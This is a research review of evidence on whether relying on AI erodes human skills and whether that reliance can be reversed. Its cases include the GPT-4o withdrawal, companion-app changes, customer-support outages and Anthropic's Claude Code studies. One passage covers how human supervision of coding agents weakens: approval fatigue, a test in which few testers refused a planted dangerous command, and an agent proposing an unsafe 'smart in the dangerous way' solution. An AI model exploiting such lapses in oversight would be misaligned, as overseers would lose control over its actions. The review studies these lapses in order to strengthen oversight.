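Calendar time is a poor guide to skill loss. The people with GPS glasses showed no loss after three months, while some dosimetrists reported one within nine. But the dosimetrists were handing over a large part of their daily work, and the people with glasses had used GPS for only 33 hours. The type of skill also matters, since the pilots' manual flying skills held up. To predict how AI will affect its staff, a hospital would learn more from the hours of practice the AI replaces than from how long it has been in use.

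People often have trouble noticing the loss. Drivers in Montreal who came to rely on GPS more did not feel more dependent on it. A pilot who still lands smoothly by hand might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the rest of their flying is fine. A doctor doing colonoscopies may find it almost impossible to notice without good records. At the detection rates in Budzyń and colleagues' study, a doctor would find adenomas in about 14 out of 50 patients before the decline and 11 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

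Some of the cancer specialists did notice that they were losing skills. But interviews are bound to overstate how often people notice, because people can describe only the losses they have noticed. The specialists also compared plans with colleagues and worked on difficult cases where the AI was visibly wrong, so they had more chances to notice than a doctor examining patients alone. Their warnings are a reason to test people's skills, but workers who report no problem may still have lost skills.

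None of this research followed people who had lost a skill to automation as they tried to get it back. The navigation training shows that practice can help ordinary adults, and aviation relies on regular practice to stop skills from fading too far, but neither shows how long an expert takes to recover. Budzyń and colleagues compared detection before and after AI arrived, so their result doesn't show whether the doctors could recover or how quickly. Ehsan and colleagues leave the speed of recovery to future research, but they could have begun studying it at their hospital, where some staff planned by hand every week and others had almost stopped. Timing both groups on the same few cases would have given a first idea of how much practice is enough.

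## What happens when an AI service is interrupted or withdrawn

People sometimes stop relying on an AI system because it stops working or its owner withdraws it. A server crashes, a company retires a model, or an app drops a feature after a regulator complains. Researchers can learn things from these events that they can't learn from experiments, because the people affected may have used the AI for years, for purposes that mattered to them, and often had no time to prepare. But much of the evidence comes from people who chose to post about the change online, and researchers have rarely followed up with them.

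### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to the older model. Within hours, people were protesting on the social network X, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

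After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move work such as brainstorming, and because they preferred its warmth. By January only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that programmers could still use GPT-4o models through the company's paid interface for developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own versions before the deadline.

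The 0.1% figure suggests that nearly everyone had moved to a newer model. But many people could still have been choosing GPT-4o, since 0.1% of every 100 million daily ChatGPT users is 100,000 people.

Nobody lost access to AI altogether on either occasion. Someone who could no longer write a business plan alone could ask GPT-5 to write it. The removals could therefore show how much people cared about one model, but not whether they had become unable to manage without AI.

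### What the protesters said they had lost

Two studies of the #keep4o posts tried to find out why people minded so much. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers independently read every post and labelled it with ten categories, such as treating the AI as a companion or using it to get more work done. A post could fit several categories or none.

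Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, but used GPT-4o mini to label them, a smaller version of the model people were campaigning to save. About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and each could count towards up to two types of reason.

| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Posts counted | All 1,482 | 22,879 that gave a reason |
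| About companionship or trust | 27% | 37% |
| About work or practical help | 13% | 11% |

In both studies, posts about companionship outnumbered posts about work by two or three to one. The true gap is probably wider, because neither figure in the bottom row is purely about work. Lai's 13% includes posts about feeling respected and understood by the AI, which sound more like companionship, and only 3.7% of the posts were about productivity. Lai's 27% seems to leave out posts that treated the AI as more than a tool, which made up 33% of the total.

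Wu's 11% covers posts about help with work, study, creative projects and everyday decisions, but also about the history people felt they shared with the model. Nearly two thirds of the posts in this category also gave trust or emotional support as a reason. In a check of 200 posts, a human reader and a panel of AI models agreed less on this category than on any other main category.

These percentages describe posts from a protest, not everyone who used GPT-4o. Ten accounts produced 28% of the posts in Lai's sample. Someone who has lost a companion has more reason to join a campaign than someone who was annoyed but moved their spreadsheet work to GPT-5. Some of the anger was also about OpenAI's behavior, as 29% of the posts in Wu's count gave users' rights or unfair treatment as a reason.

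Hardly any posts described being unable to cope. Lai's readers agreed on only one post about depending on the model to make decisions, and on 27 about it taking the place of other people. A creative professional called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business", which describes harm to their work but doesn't show whether their creative skills had declined. The scarcity of posts about being unable to cope is only weak evidence that people were fine, because campaigners trying to get a companion back have little reason to mention that they have stopped seeing their friends.

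GPT-4o's successors may have been just as supportive. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested GPT-4o and two later models in 14 scripted conversations about subjects like grief, loneliness and panic attacks. Their own company's software rated the replies for empathy, giving GPT-4o an average of 8.73 out of 10 and the later models 8.80 and 8.83. The newest model they tested was a small version of GPT-5, which may differ from the one most protesters were complaining about. A ten-message script also can't reproduce months of shared history. But if the result holds more generally, the protesters had lost a familiar partner but could still get a similar amount of sympathy from the newer models.

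### Changes to AI companions

People with AI partners have often had to deal with model updates. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied the 1,506 top-ranked posts in a Reddit community of that name, written between December 2024 and August 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic and an AI model to interpret the groups. Roughly 17% of the posts were about coping with model updates and loss.

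Many of these users described grief. Others had prepared, for example by saving old conversations or writing down how a companion spoke so that they could recreate it on a new model. One had applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to GPT-4o and "get my baby back".

The AI model also labelled each post for harms and benefits. It labelled 9.5% of posts as acknowledging emotional dependence, 4.3% as describing avoidance of real relationships, and 71% as reporting no negative effects. These labels are fairly rough, since a second AI model agreed with them only moderately. The sample is also likely to present AI partners too favourably in some ways, because the community exists to support these relationships. It is likely to exaggerate the pain of losing them too, because people who gave up an AI partner without much trouble have little reason to keep posting there.

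In an earlier case, on 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. Roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion, which now answered their advances with "let's change the subject". Seven weeks after the order, the company let anyone who had joined before February go back to the old version.

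*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts in a Reddit community for Replika users before and after the update, and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterwards. Posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Given the timing, the update probably caused this fivefold rise, though even afterwards only about 1 post in 150 concerned mental health. Post counts also don't show how many people were distressed, because some upset people may post repeatedly and others not at all.

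*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined Reddit posts about 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms. Immediately after these events, posts expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking on average. Several of these effects were larger when the change removed features that people used to maintain their relationship with the AI. However, unless users had lost access completely, the study included a change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly to it. The results show that the distress can be serious, but an ordinary update to a companion app probably causes much less of it.

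### Grief and the ability to cope

Grief over losing an AI, like the separation distress measured in the trials of emotional conversation, shows that the person valued it, but not that using it weakened their ability to cope. Someone whose dog dies may cry for weeks and still go to work, cook dinner and phone a friend. To show that an AI had weakened someone's ability to cope, researchers would need to compare how that person handled a bad week before they first used it and after it was gone. None of the studies of GPT-4o, Replika or the AI-partner community made this comparison.

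A rise in suicidal posts is alarming whatever the explanation, but the shock of the loss could account for all of the harm. Severe grief can leave someone unable to cope for a while, and this could happen even to a person whose friendships and coping skills were as good as when they installed the app.

One member of the AI-partner community had borderline personality disorder and found talking to people exhausting. Conversations with an AI called Solin were restful and left this person with more energy for human friends. The person wrote, "Solin isn't my life, and I could technically live without him." If that is accurate, losing Solin would hurt and might mean seeing those friends less, but relying on the AI had not eroded the friendships.

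People can also lose the ability to work without a service they feel no attachment to, and posts about grief would not reveal this. An accountant might feel nothing for the software that prepares the accounts, and discover only when it fails that they no longer know how to do the work themselves.

### Customer support during outages

Brief failures of an AI tool at a large software company let researchers directly measure how well customer-support workers did without it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 of these workers, who answered customers' questions by text chat. The company gradually gave them the tool, which suggested replies, and those who had it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average.

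The tool occasionally failed for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats without any suggestions, normally 30–40%, rose to almost 100%. Workers had to keep answering customers on their own, so each outage tested how they worked when the AI was withdrawn without warning. The researchers compared how long chats took during these outages with how long they had taken before the workers had AI.

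During an outage, workers who had used the AI for only a month were barely faster than they had been before they started using it. After three months of use, they were clearly faster. They seem to have learned from the AI's suggestions and kept some of the benefit when the suggestions stopped.

Workers who never had the AI also improved with experience, from resolving about 1.8 problems an hour to about 2.5 in their first eight to ten months. But experience alone should have helped everyone, and the gain during outages appeared only among workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) suggests why these workers learned when the Turkish school students who copied answers from a chatbot did not. A support worker who tries out a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts, whereas a student who copies a solution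 skips the practice.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result:

- The outage data measured speed, and a short chat may be one in which the worker failed to solve the problem.
- Workers decided for themselves how closely to follow the AI, and those who followed it may have been keener to learn.
- Chats were 15–25% shorter than before AI during outages, but only 10–15% shorter when the AI was working. The workers were surely not better off without it, so the chats that came in during outages were probably different.
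- The most skilled workers gave slightly worse service when they had the AI. The researchers did not look at this group separately during outages, so the average could hide a loss of skill among them.

Over five months, the workers also came to rely on the AI more, following a growing share of its suggestions. This included the most skilled workers, who gained little from the suggestions. On average, the workers also got faster without the AI, though someone who saw only their growing reliance might have suspected that they were losing their skills.

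### Developers who hold back tasks

Some software developers avoid working without AI even when paid to do so. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described this when reporting on a study it began in August 2025 to measure how much time AI saved. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience. They chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

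METR's study ran into trouble because developers did not want to risk having to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks this was mainly because developers expected AI to save them more time than before, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

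The developers sounded more unwilling than unable to work without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. This developer expected to be able to finish such tasks alone but dreaded the extra 18 hours. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That trip is slow and annoying, but possible for anyone who can still walk.

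On the tasks they did submit, newly recruited developers took about 4% less time with AI than without it, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more. They were about as fast alone on these tasks. METR believes the real time savings were larger, because developers left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Those tasks may also be the ones that would reveal any lost skill. METR did not compare the developers' unaided work with what they could do a year or two earlier, so the study can't rule out that some had got worse.

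Offering developers more money could help show whether they are only unwilling to work without AI or have lost the skill. If the pay is high enough, those who are only unwilling will do the work about as well as they used to, while those who have lost the skill will take longer or do it badly whatever the pay. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, mainly to stop people from holding back tasks. These could also help answer this question if METR had records of similar work from before the developers used AI.

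If a company's AI tools failed for a week, it could tell developers who were unwilling to work without them to get on with the job, but developers who had lost the skill would need time to relearn it. Withdrawal tests could also run into the recruitment trouble that METR had. If the people who depend most on AI don't take part, the tests will underestimate how common dependence is.

### Where people turned next

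None of these studies followed the same people long enough after a withdrawal to see whether they recovered. The posts Lai studied cover nine days. Wu's cover eight months, and the number of posts gradually fell after GPT-4o's retirement, but that could mean people felt better, found a substitute or gave up. Many Replika users could have their old companion back after seven weeks, and the support workers had their AI back within hours. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the final retirement. Researchers could have used that time to survey some GPT-4o users about their friendships and mood, then contacted them again six months later.

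There is a little more evidence about people moving to another AI. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 of its users. Do and colleagues report that these users often tried to recreate their companion on another platform. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, had copied old conversations into a new account to carry on with the same characters. Only 2.3% of the #keep4o posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. One campaigner wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and Lai suggests that many of them did not believe their companion could exist outside GPT-4o.

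A person who recreates an AI companion elsewhere clearly wants one, but this doesn't show whether they need it. They are hardly ever without an AI to talk to, so they don't find out whether they could cope alone or with the support of friends.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether people went back to human support. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes that companion apps end relationships more gently and help users build stronger ones with other people, but nobody recorded how often users built them without such help after losing GPT-4o or Soulmate. The best evidence is still the experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks and saw more of other people, though few of them had been using it for companionship.

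## Evidence on people who check the work of AI systems

When an AI service shuts down, its users know at once they have to manage without it. People who check, correct or stop what an AI system does have a harder job, because the system usually seems to be working normally when it makes a mistake.

Checking an AI system's work becomes even harder as the checker's own skills fade. For example, an editor who checks software's translations from Spanish may lose the Spanish needed to spot a mistranslation, judge whether the software can be trusted with contracts, and take over if it can't.

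### The ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem concerns industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered operators who had once controlled a process by hand and now watched a computer do it, stepping in when something went wrong. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could, which left people with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The argument runs:

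1. Control skills fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. After years of watching a computer, an expert may have become inexperienced again.
2. Knowledge fades too. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often.
3. An operator who has only been watching doesn't know the plant's current state in enough detail. Operators who worked by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it.
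4. Operators have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than normal just when they have less.
5. Watching is also difficult. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.
6. The company installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator. The operator can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

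Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training. This need could go unnoticed in the first generation of automated plants because their operators had learned the job by hand. Some operators apparently missed controlling the process by hand. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process back to manual.

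In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argues from earlier research into skill and attention and does not measure how far operators declined. Some of her argument applies less well to AI. For example, a lawyer reviewing a contract drafted by AI can take all afternoon, whereas a plant operator may have only minutes. But judging a system that is better than its supervisor has, if anything, become harder. Strauch's later article, which reuses Bainbridge's title, describes the problems as still unresolved.

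### Engineers who supervise Claude

In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) studied staff who used its AI model, Claude. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic's researchers describe a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but using Claude may erode those skills. One engineer worried less about working alone than about "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that someone with less experience might have accepted.

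Other engineers were unconcerned. One admitted to losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another said that people who worry about getting rusty assume coding will someday return to how it was before AI. That is a good response to the fear of having to write code by hand again, but it doesn't address supervision, because reviewers need coding skills while the AI is still writing the code.

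The evidence for the paradox comes entirely from the interviews. None of the 24 questions in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* were about losing skills or catching errors. The closest was "Estimate what percentage of your work you could currently fully delegate to Claude". More than half of respondents chose the lowest option, 0–20%, which could mean that they checked everything or handed over a fifth of their job unchecked. Respondents had to give their names, which may have discouraged them from admitting to careless work. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so they may have had stronger views than their colleagues.

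The session records show that people gave Claude less input over time. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of user messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Average task difficulty also rose, from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. These changes could have happened because Claude improved, or because engineers learned to give better instructions or became less careful.

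### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

A later Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how oversight changes with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, such as editing a file, unless they changed the settings. New users let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next.)

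Experienced users seem to have changed how they supervise Claude rather than stopped supervising it. They interrupt it more often, but some of that increase would be expected even if they were no more watchful, because a user who doesn't approve each action has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes more cautiously that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

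Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing the settings to suit their preferences, according to an extract from the study republished by The Greek Courier (2026). People who reach 750 sessions are also not a representative group, since those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before then.

On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions help when the system can detect that something is unclear, but not when it makes a mistake without any sign of doubt. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether users stepped in at the right moments, since someone could interrupt often and still miss the one command that deletes a database.

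### Six months of self-assessment

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked students and staff at a German institute of technology whether they could check answers to problems. They ran the survey three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Between the first and third surveys, the share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%.

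| Share who said they could | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve difficult problems on their own | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Check answers to complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |

These figures are weak evidence of a loss of skill. The fall from 86% to 68% is roughly a fall from 18 people out of 21 to 15 out of 22, which could easily be chance. Some participants left and others joined, and the share who were students rose from 43% to 61%. There was no comparison group without AI. People may also have become more realistic about their abilities after seeing more AI mistakes.

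Each survey included the same four mathematics problems, which participants could use ChatGPT to solve. About half got the right answer to the hardest problem, which involved maximising a profit under several constraints, in each survey (50%, 47% and 48%). One of the paper's tables gives the last figure as 13%, but 11 correct answers out of 23 is 48%. The share who said they could prove their answer was correct rose from 67% to 80%, although people's general confidence in checking complex problems fell slightly.

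By the third survey, 94% thought their answer to this problem was right. The gap between that figure and the 48% accuracy rate probably overstates their overconfidence, because Hümmer and colleagues meant the confidence question for people who had used ChatGPT, while the accuracy rate covers everyone who answered. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat confidence as a measure of skill. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested anyone's ability to check AI solutions, and suggest that future studies give people solutions containing deliberate errors.

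### Catching a dangerous command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

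Loss of skill probably doesn't explain this drop, because people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within one session. They more likely stopped reading the requests closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Bainbridge's point about attention would predict much the same.

People may catch a larger share of errors at work than the testers did, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose from a careless click. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, which gave it a reason to emphasise how badly people did.

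In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. They weren't necessarily careless about the requests, since 97% of them may have been fine. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people still use their judgement when they have one important decision to make instead of hundreds of small ones. However, people can also reject a plan because they want something different, without having found a mistake in it.

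Researchers would need to test the same reviewers before and after months of using AI to find out whether it weakens their ability to catch errors. The colonoscopy study made a before-and-after comparison of how often doctors found growths in patients, but it didn't test whether they noticed the AI's mistakes.

### Good reasons to check less

People may check less because the AI deserves more trust. Many of the engineers in Anthropic's study said they began by giving Claude simple tasks and moved on to harder ones as it did well. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. The engineers tended to delegate work that was easy to verify or where mistakes mattered little.

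A company can be right to trust an AI even while the person reviewing its work is getting worse at catching mistakes. Suppose the AI makes 10 mistakes in every 100 tasks and the reviewer catches 8, so 2 get through. The AI then improves to 2 mistakes, and the reviewer, now out of practice, catches only 1. Half as many mistakes get through as before, so the company has good reason to be pleased. But if a faulty update brings the AI back to 10 mistakes and the reviewer still catches half, 5 will get through, up from the original 2.

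People may also have moved their checking to a different stage. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish between separate forms of oversight: auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress and steering the agent. A programmer who stops approving each action but reads the finished code carefully has switched from monitoring to auditing, and would look careless if judged by the approval rate.

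Supervisors also may not need all the skills of the people who used to do the work. A restaurant owner can tell that the soup is too salty without being able to cook. Several Anthropic engineers pointed out that programming has changed like this before. When newer languages began to manage memory automatically, most programmers lost a deep understanding of how memory worked but could still write good software. But an AI agent is much less predictable than those languages, which manage memory by fixed rules and so rarely need checking.

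Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to study whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through technical work. The analysis is relevant to which skills a supervisor needs, but getting a program to run is easier than noticing a security flaw in it.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting errors in AI output and comparing what reviewers catch in ordinary work with what they catch when told there is an error.

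| Why people check less | Planted errors in ordinary work | When told there is an error | If the AI gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| They trust the AI for good reason | They still catch most of the serious ones | They find it | They soon check more |
| Their attention has faded | They miss more than they used to | They find it | They are slow to notice |
| Their skill has faded | They miss more than they used to | They often can't find it | Checking more helps only a little |

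Researchers would need to compare the reviewers with similar people who had kept doing the work by hand, because the errors in the second test might be harder to catch. They should also count how often reviewers reject good work, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often, so planting errors too often could make reviewers more suspicious than they normally are.

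### Where new reviewers come from

Most people who can review code learned how by writing it, and AI now does much of that work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generates about three quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. Today's engineers can draw on years of writing code themselves, but their successors may not have that experience.

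One senior engineer at Anthropic mainly used Claude when they already knew what a good answer should look like. They had gained that ability by learning to program "the hard way", and thought someone starting out now would need a lot of deliberate effort to develop it. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) argues that if AI eliminates entry-level jobs, there will eventually be fewer senior engineers.

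A shortage of reviewers could take years to appear and be hard to fix by then. Suppose a company has 20 reviewers, two retire each year, and training a replacement takes eight years. If the company stops taking on trainees today, those already in training will keep the number at 20 for eight more years. After ten years it will have 16 reviewers, and someone may raise the alarm. But trainees who start then won't be ready until year 18, when the last of those 16 will be retiring.

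The problem is even harder to see if the company keeps hiring trainees but lets AI do their practice work, because it will always have 20 people with the title of reviewer. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, which gives some reason to worry about this.

AI could also help train reviewers. Another senior Anthropic engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. A trainee who asks an AI why a piece of code is unsafe may learn more than one who waits a day for a busy colleague to explain. The supply of reviewers depends on whether trainees can later find mistakes without such help, which their speed at finishing tasks doesn't measure.

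### When a firm pays for practice

A company could have people do some of the work, even when AI would do it better. Singh and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when this is profitable. The model has two periods and a worker whose unaided output, s, is lower than the AI's, A. In each period the AI fails with probability p, and the worker then does the task alone. The company chooses how involved the worker is when the AI works, from h = 0 (not at all) to h = 1 (fully).

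Involving the worker lowers output while the AI is working, but it changes the worker's skill by

(1 − p)[h(φp + γ) − γ](A − s)

where φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed at which skill fades. The worker's skill holds steady when h = γ/(φp + γ). With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the values in one of the paper's examples, an AI that fails 45% of the time requires an involvement of 57%. If it fails only 5% of the time, the figure rises to 92%, because the worker gets so little practice from its failures. This matches Bainbridge's conclusion that the most reliable systems may need the most training.

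A reliable AI also gives the company less reason to pay for that practice. If workers can't move to another employer, their skill is useful to the company only when the AI fails. The company gains from a little more involvement in the first period if

β(φp₁ + γ)(Rp₂ − w) > Rδ

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two periods, R is the revenue from a full load of work, and w is how fast wages rise with skill. β is the weight the company gives to the second period, and δ measures how much involvement reduces output. The left side is the value of having a more skilled worker later, and the right side is the cost in lost output now.

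In the same example, the AI's output is 0.5 in the first period, and its failure rate is expected to fall from 45% to 35%. The company fully involves workers whose skill is below about 0.22, partly involves those between 0.22 and 0.29, and doesn't involve those above 0.29. The least skilled get the most practice because they learn fastest and cost less to employ. If the company expects the failure rate to fall to 30%, it gives workers no practice. These numbers are illustrative, and few companies would use an AI that failed a third of the time.

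The results change when workers can move between two companies that pay the same market wage. Workers prefer a job that builds their skills, so companies can recruit them by offering practice. This works best for people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill adds more to their future pay. Practice can therefore shift from the least skilled workers to the most skilled, even though a profession needs the least skilled to practice so that they can become reviewers.

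Mobility can also reduce the total amount of practice, because a company that trains someone may lose them to a competitor. Singh and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions when workers don't care much about building skills. In another example, one of two identical companies ends up fully involving its workers in the first period, while the other doesn't involve them at all. The company that provides no practice earns more per worker (7.732 compared with 7.465), because both companies can later employ the workers that only one trained.

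The model has not been fitted to data, and it assumes that everyone knows when the AI has failed, whereas finding that out is a reviewer's main job and the hardest part of oversight. In the model, a failure only reduces the company's output, but a missed error in a drug dose could kill a patient. A hospital that had to pay for such errors would have more reason to keep its staff in practice than the model suggests, provided it found out about them.

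## How reversibility can be measured, and what current evaluations measure

A reviewer who misses more errors than before may need a week of practice or several years of it, and a score from a single day cannot show which. To find out how reversible someone's reliance is, a test would have to measure four things:

- how well people perform without the AI after using it, compared with similar people who never used it
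- how much time and effort they need to recover
- whether they are willing to stop when stopping is possible
- whether human alternatives still exist, such as friends, teachers or colleagues who know the job.

A good result on one of these measures can hide a bad result on another. A translator may still work as well as ever without AI but refuse to do it. A teenager may be willing to delete a companion app but have no one left to call.

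### Unaided performance as a ratio

The simplest measure of unaided performance is a ratio, where 1 means no loss. The last column below is calculated from published figures, and the researchers did not report it themselves.

| Study | After using AI | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 0.78 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 0.92 |
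| Liu and colleagues, reading | 76% | 89% | 0.85 |
| Budzyń and colleagues, colonoscopy | 22.4% | 28.4% | 0.79 |

(The 74% in Liu and colleagues' paper, instead of the 73% on their web page, would give 0.77.)

The table is not a reliable ranking, partly because the order depends on whether one counts successes or failures. The first fraction experiment looks worse than the reading experiment if one counts problems solved, but better if one counts failures. In the reading experiment, AI users failed on 24% of questions and the others on 11%, or 2.2 times as many failures. In the first fraction experiment, the rates were 43% and 27%, or 1.6 times as many.

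The colonoscopy ratio is a different kind of measure from the ratios for the fraction experiments. Many patients have no adenomas, so even a perfect doctor would score far below 100%, and nobody knows how far. The ratio also compares doctors' results after AI had become routine with their own earlier results, whereas Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments compared different people after about ten minutes of use. Flaws in a study, such as the uneven screening in the first fraction experiment, remain in any ratio calculated from it.

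The comparison with people who never used AI will also get harder. Researchers may soon struggle to find adults who have never used a chatbot for common tasks like writing, and the few who remain will be unusual in other ways.

### Time and effort to recover

None of these ratios gives a recovery time, because each comes from one round of testing after the AI was gone. Suppose someone's ratio is 0.78 and the remaining gap halves every h weeks of practice. After t weeks, the ratio is

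1 − 0.22 / 2^(t/h)

Two people with the same ratio of 0.78 on the day they lose access to the AI can recover at very different speeds. To reach 0.95, each has to shrink the gap from 0.22 to 0.05, which takes 2.14 halvings. If the gap halves every two weeks, recovery to that level takes a little over four weeks. If it halves every 2.3 years, as in one example from the mathematical models, it takes nearly five years. If output follows the ratio, the first person loses about three days' work over the whole recovery and the second loses almost nine months' work.

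In several of those models, the speed of relearning also largely determined whether people could return, so leaving it out is a serious gap. Measuring it requires testing people repeatedly and recording how they practised, because recovering in a month with a full-time tutor takes more resources than recovering in a month by doing one's ordinary job.

### Willingness to stop and human alternatives

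Hours of use are a poor measure of willingness to stop, because people also spend hours on things they would gladly give up. Similarly, Khan and Blagrove (2026) argue in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* that time spent with a robot cannot stand in for preference, since even infants do not reliably prefer the person who does most of their routine care. To show a preference, researchers have to offer the person an alternative.

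A test of people's willingness to stop using an AI could offer them a real choice and ask how much they would need to be paid to go without it for a week. Their answers would partly reflect how much time the AI saves them. Someone who saves five hours a week and values their time at £25 an hour should ask for about £125, even if they have lost no skill. But if long-term users ask for £200 and comparable new users ask for £125, long use may have made stopping harder.

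Human alternatives also need a practical test. Most people can name a friend they would call in a crisis, but the friend may not answer. Researchers could ask participants to get help with a real problem from another person within a day, and record whether they managed it. Similarly, a hospital or company could count the staff who would be able to do the work without AI at short notice.

### A trial that would measure all four

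An insurance company about to give its claims handlers an AI assistant could run such a trial. It would assign whole offices at random, because handlers who use AI may stop asking each other for help, which affects everyone in the office. Over one year, some offices would work without AI, some would have it for only the last three months, and some would have it throughout. Comparing three months of use with twelve would show whether longer use makes it harder to return to working without AI.

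| Stage | What happens | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Nobody has AI | Unaided speed and accuracy; who helps whom |
| Months 1–12 | Offices get AI for 0, 3 or 12 months | How much people use AI; how often they still ask colleagues |
| Months 13–15 | Nobody has AI; half the offices in each group get weekly coaching | Unaided work on day 1 and after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks; hours of practice |
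| Months 16–23 | Everyone may use AI or not | How much they use it; the payment they would accept to go a week without it |
| Month 24 | One more week without AI | Whether recovered skill has lasted; how many people could run each office by hand |

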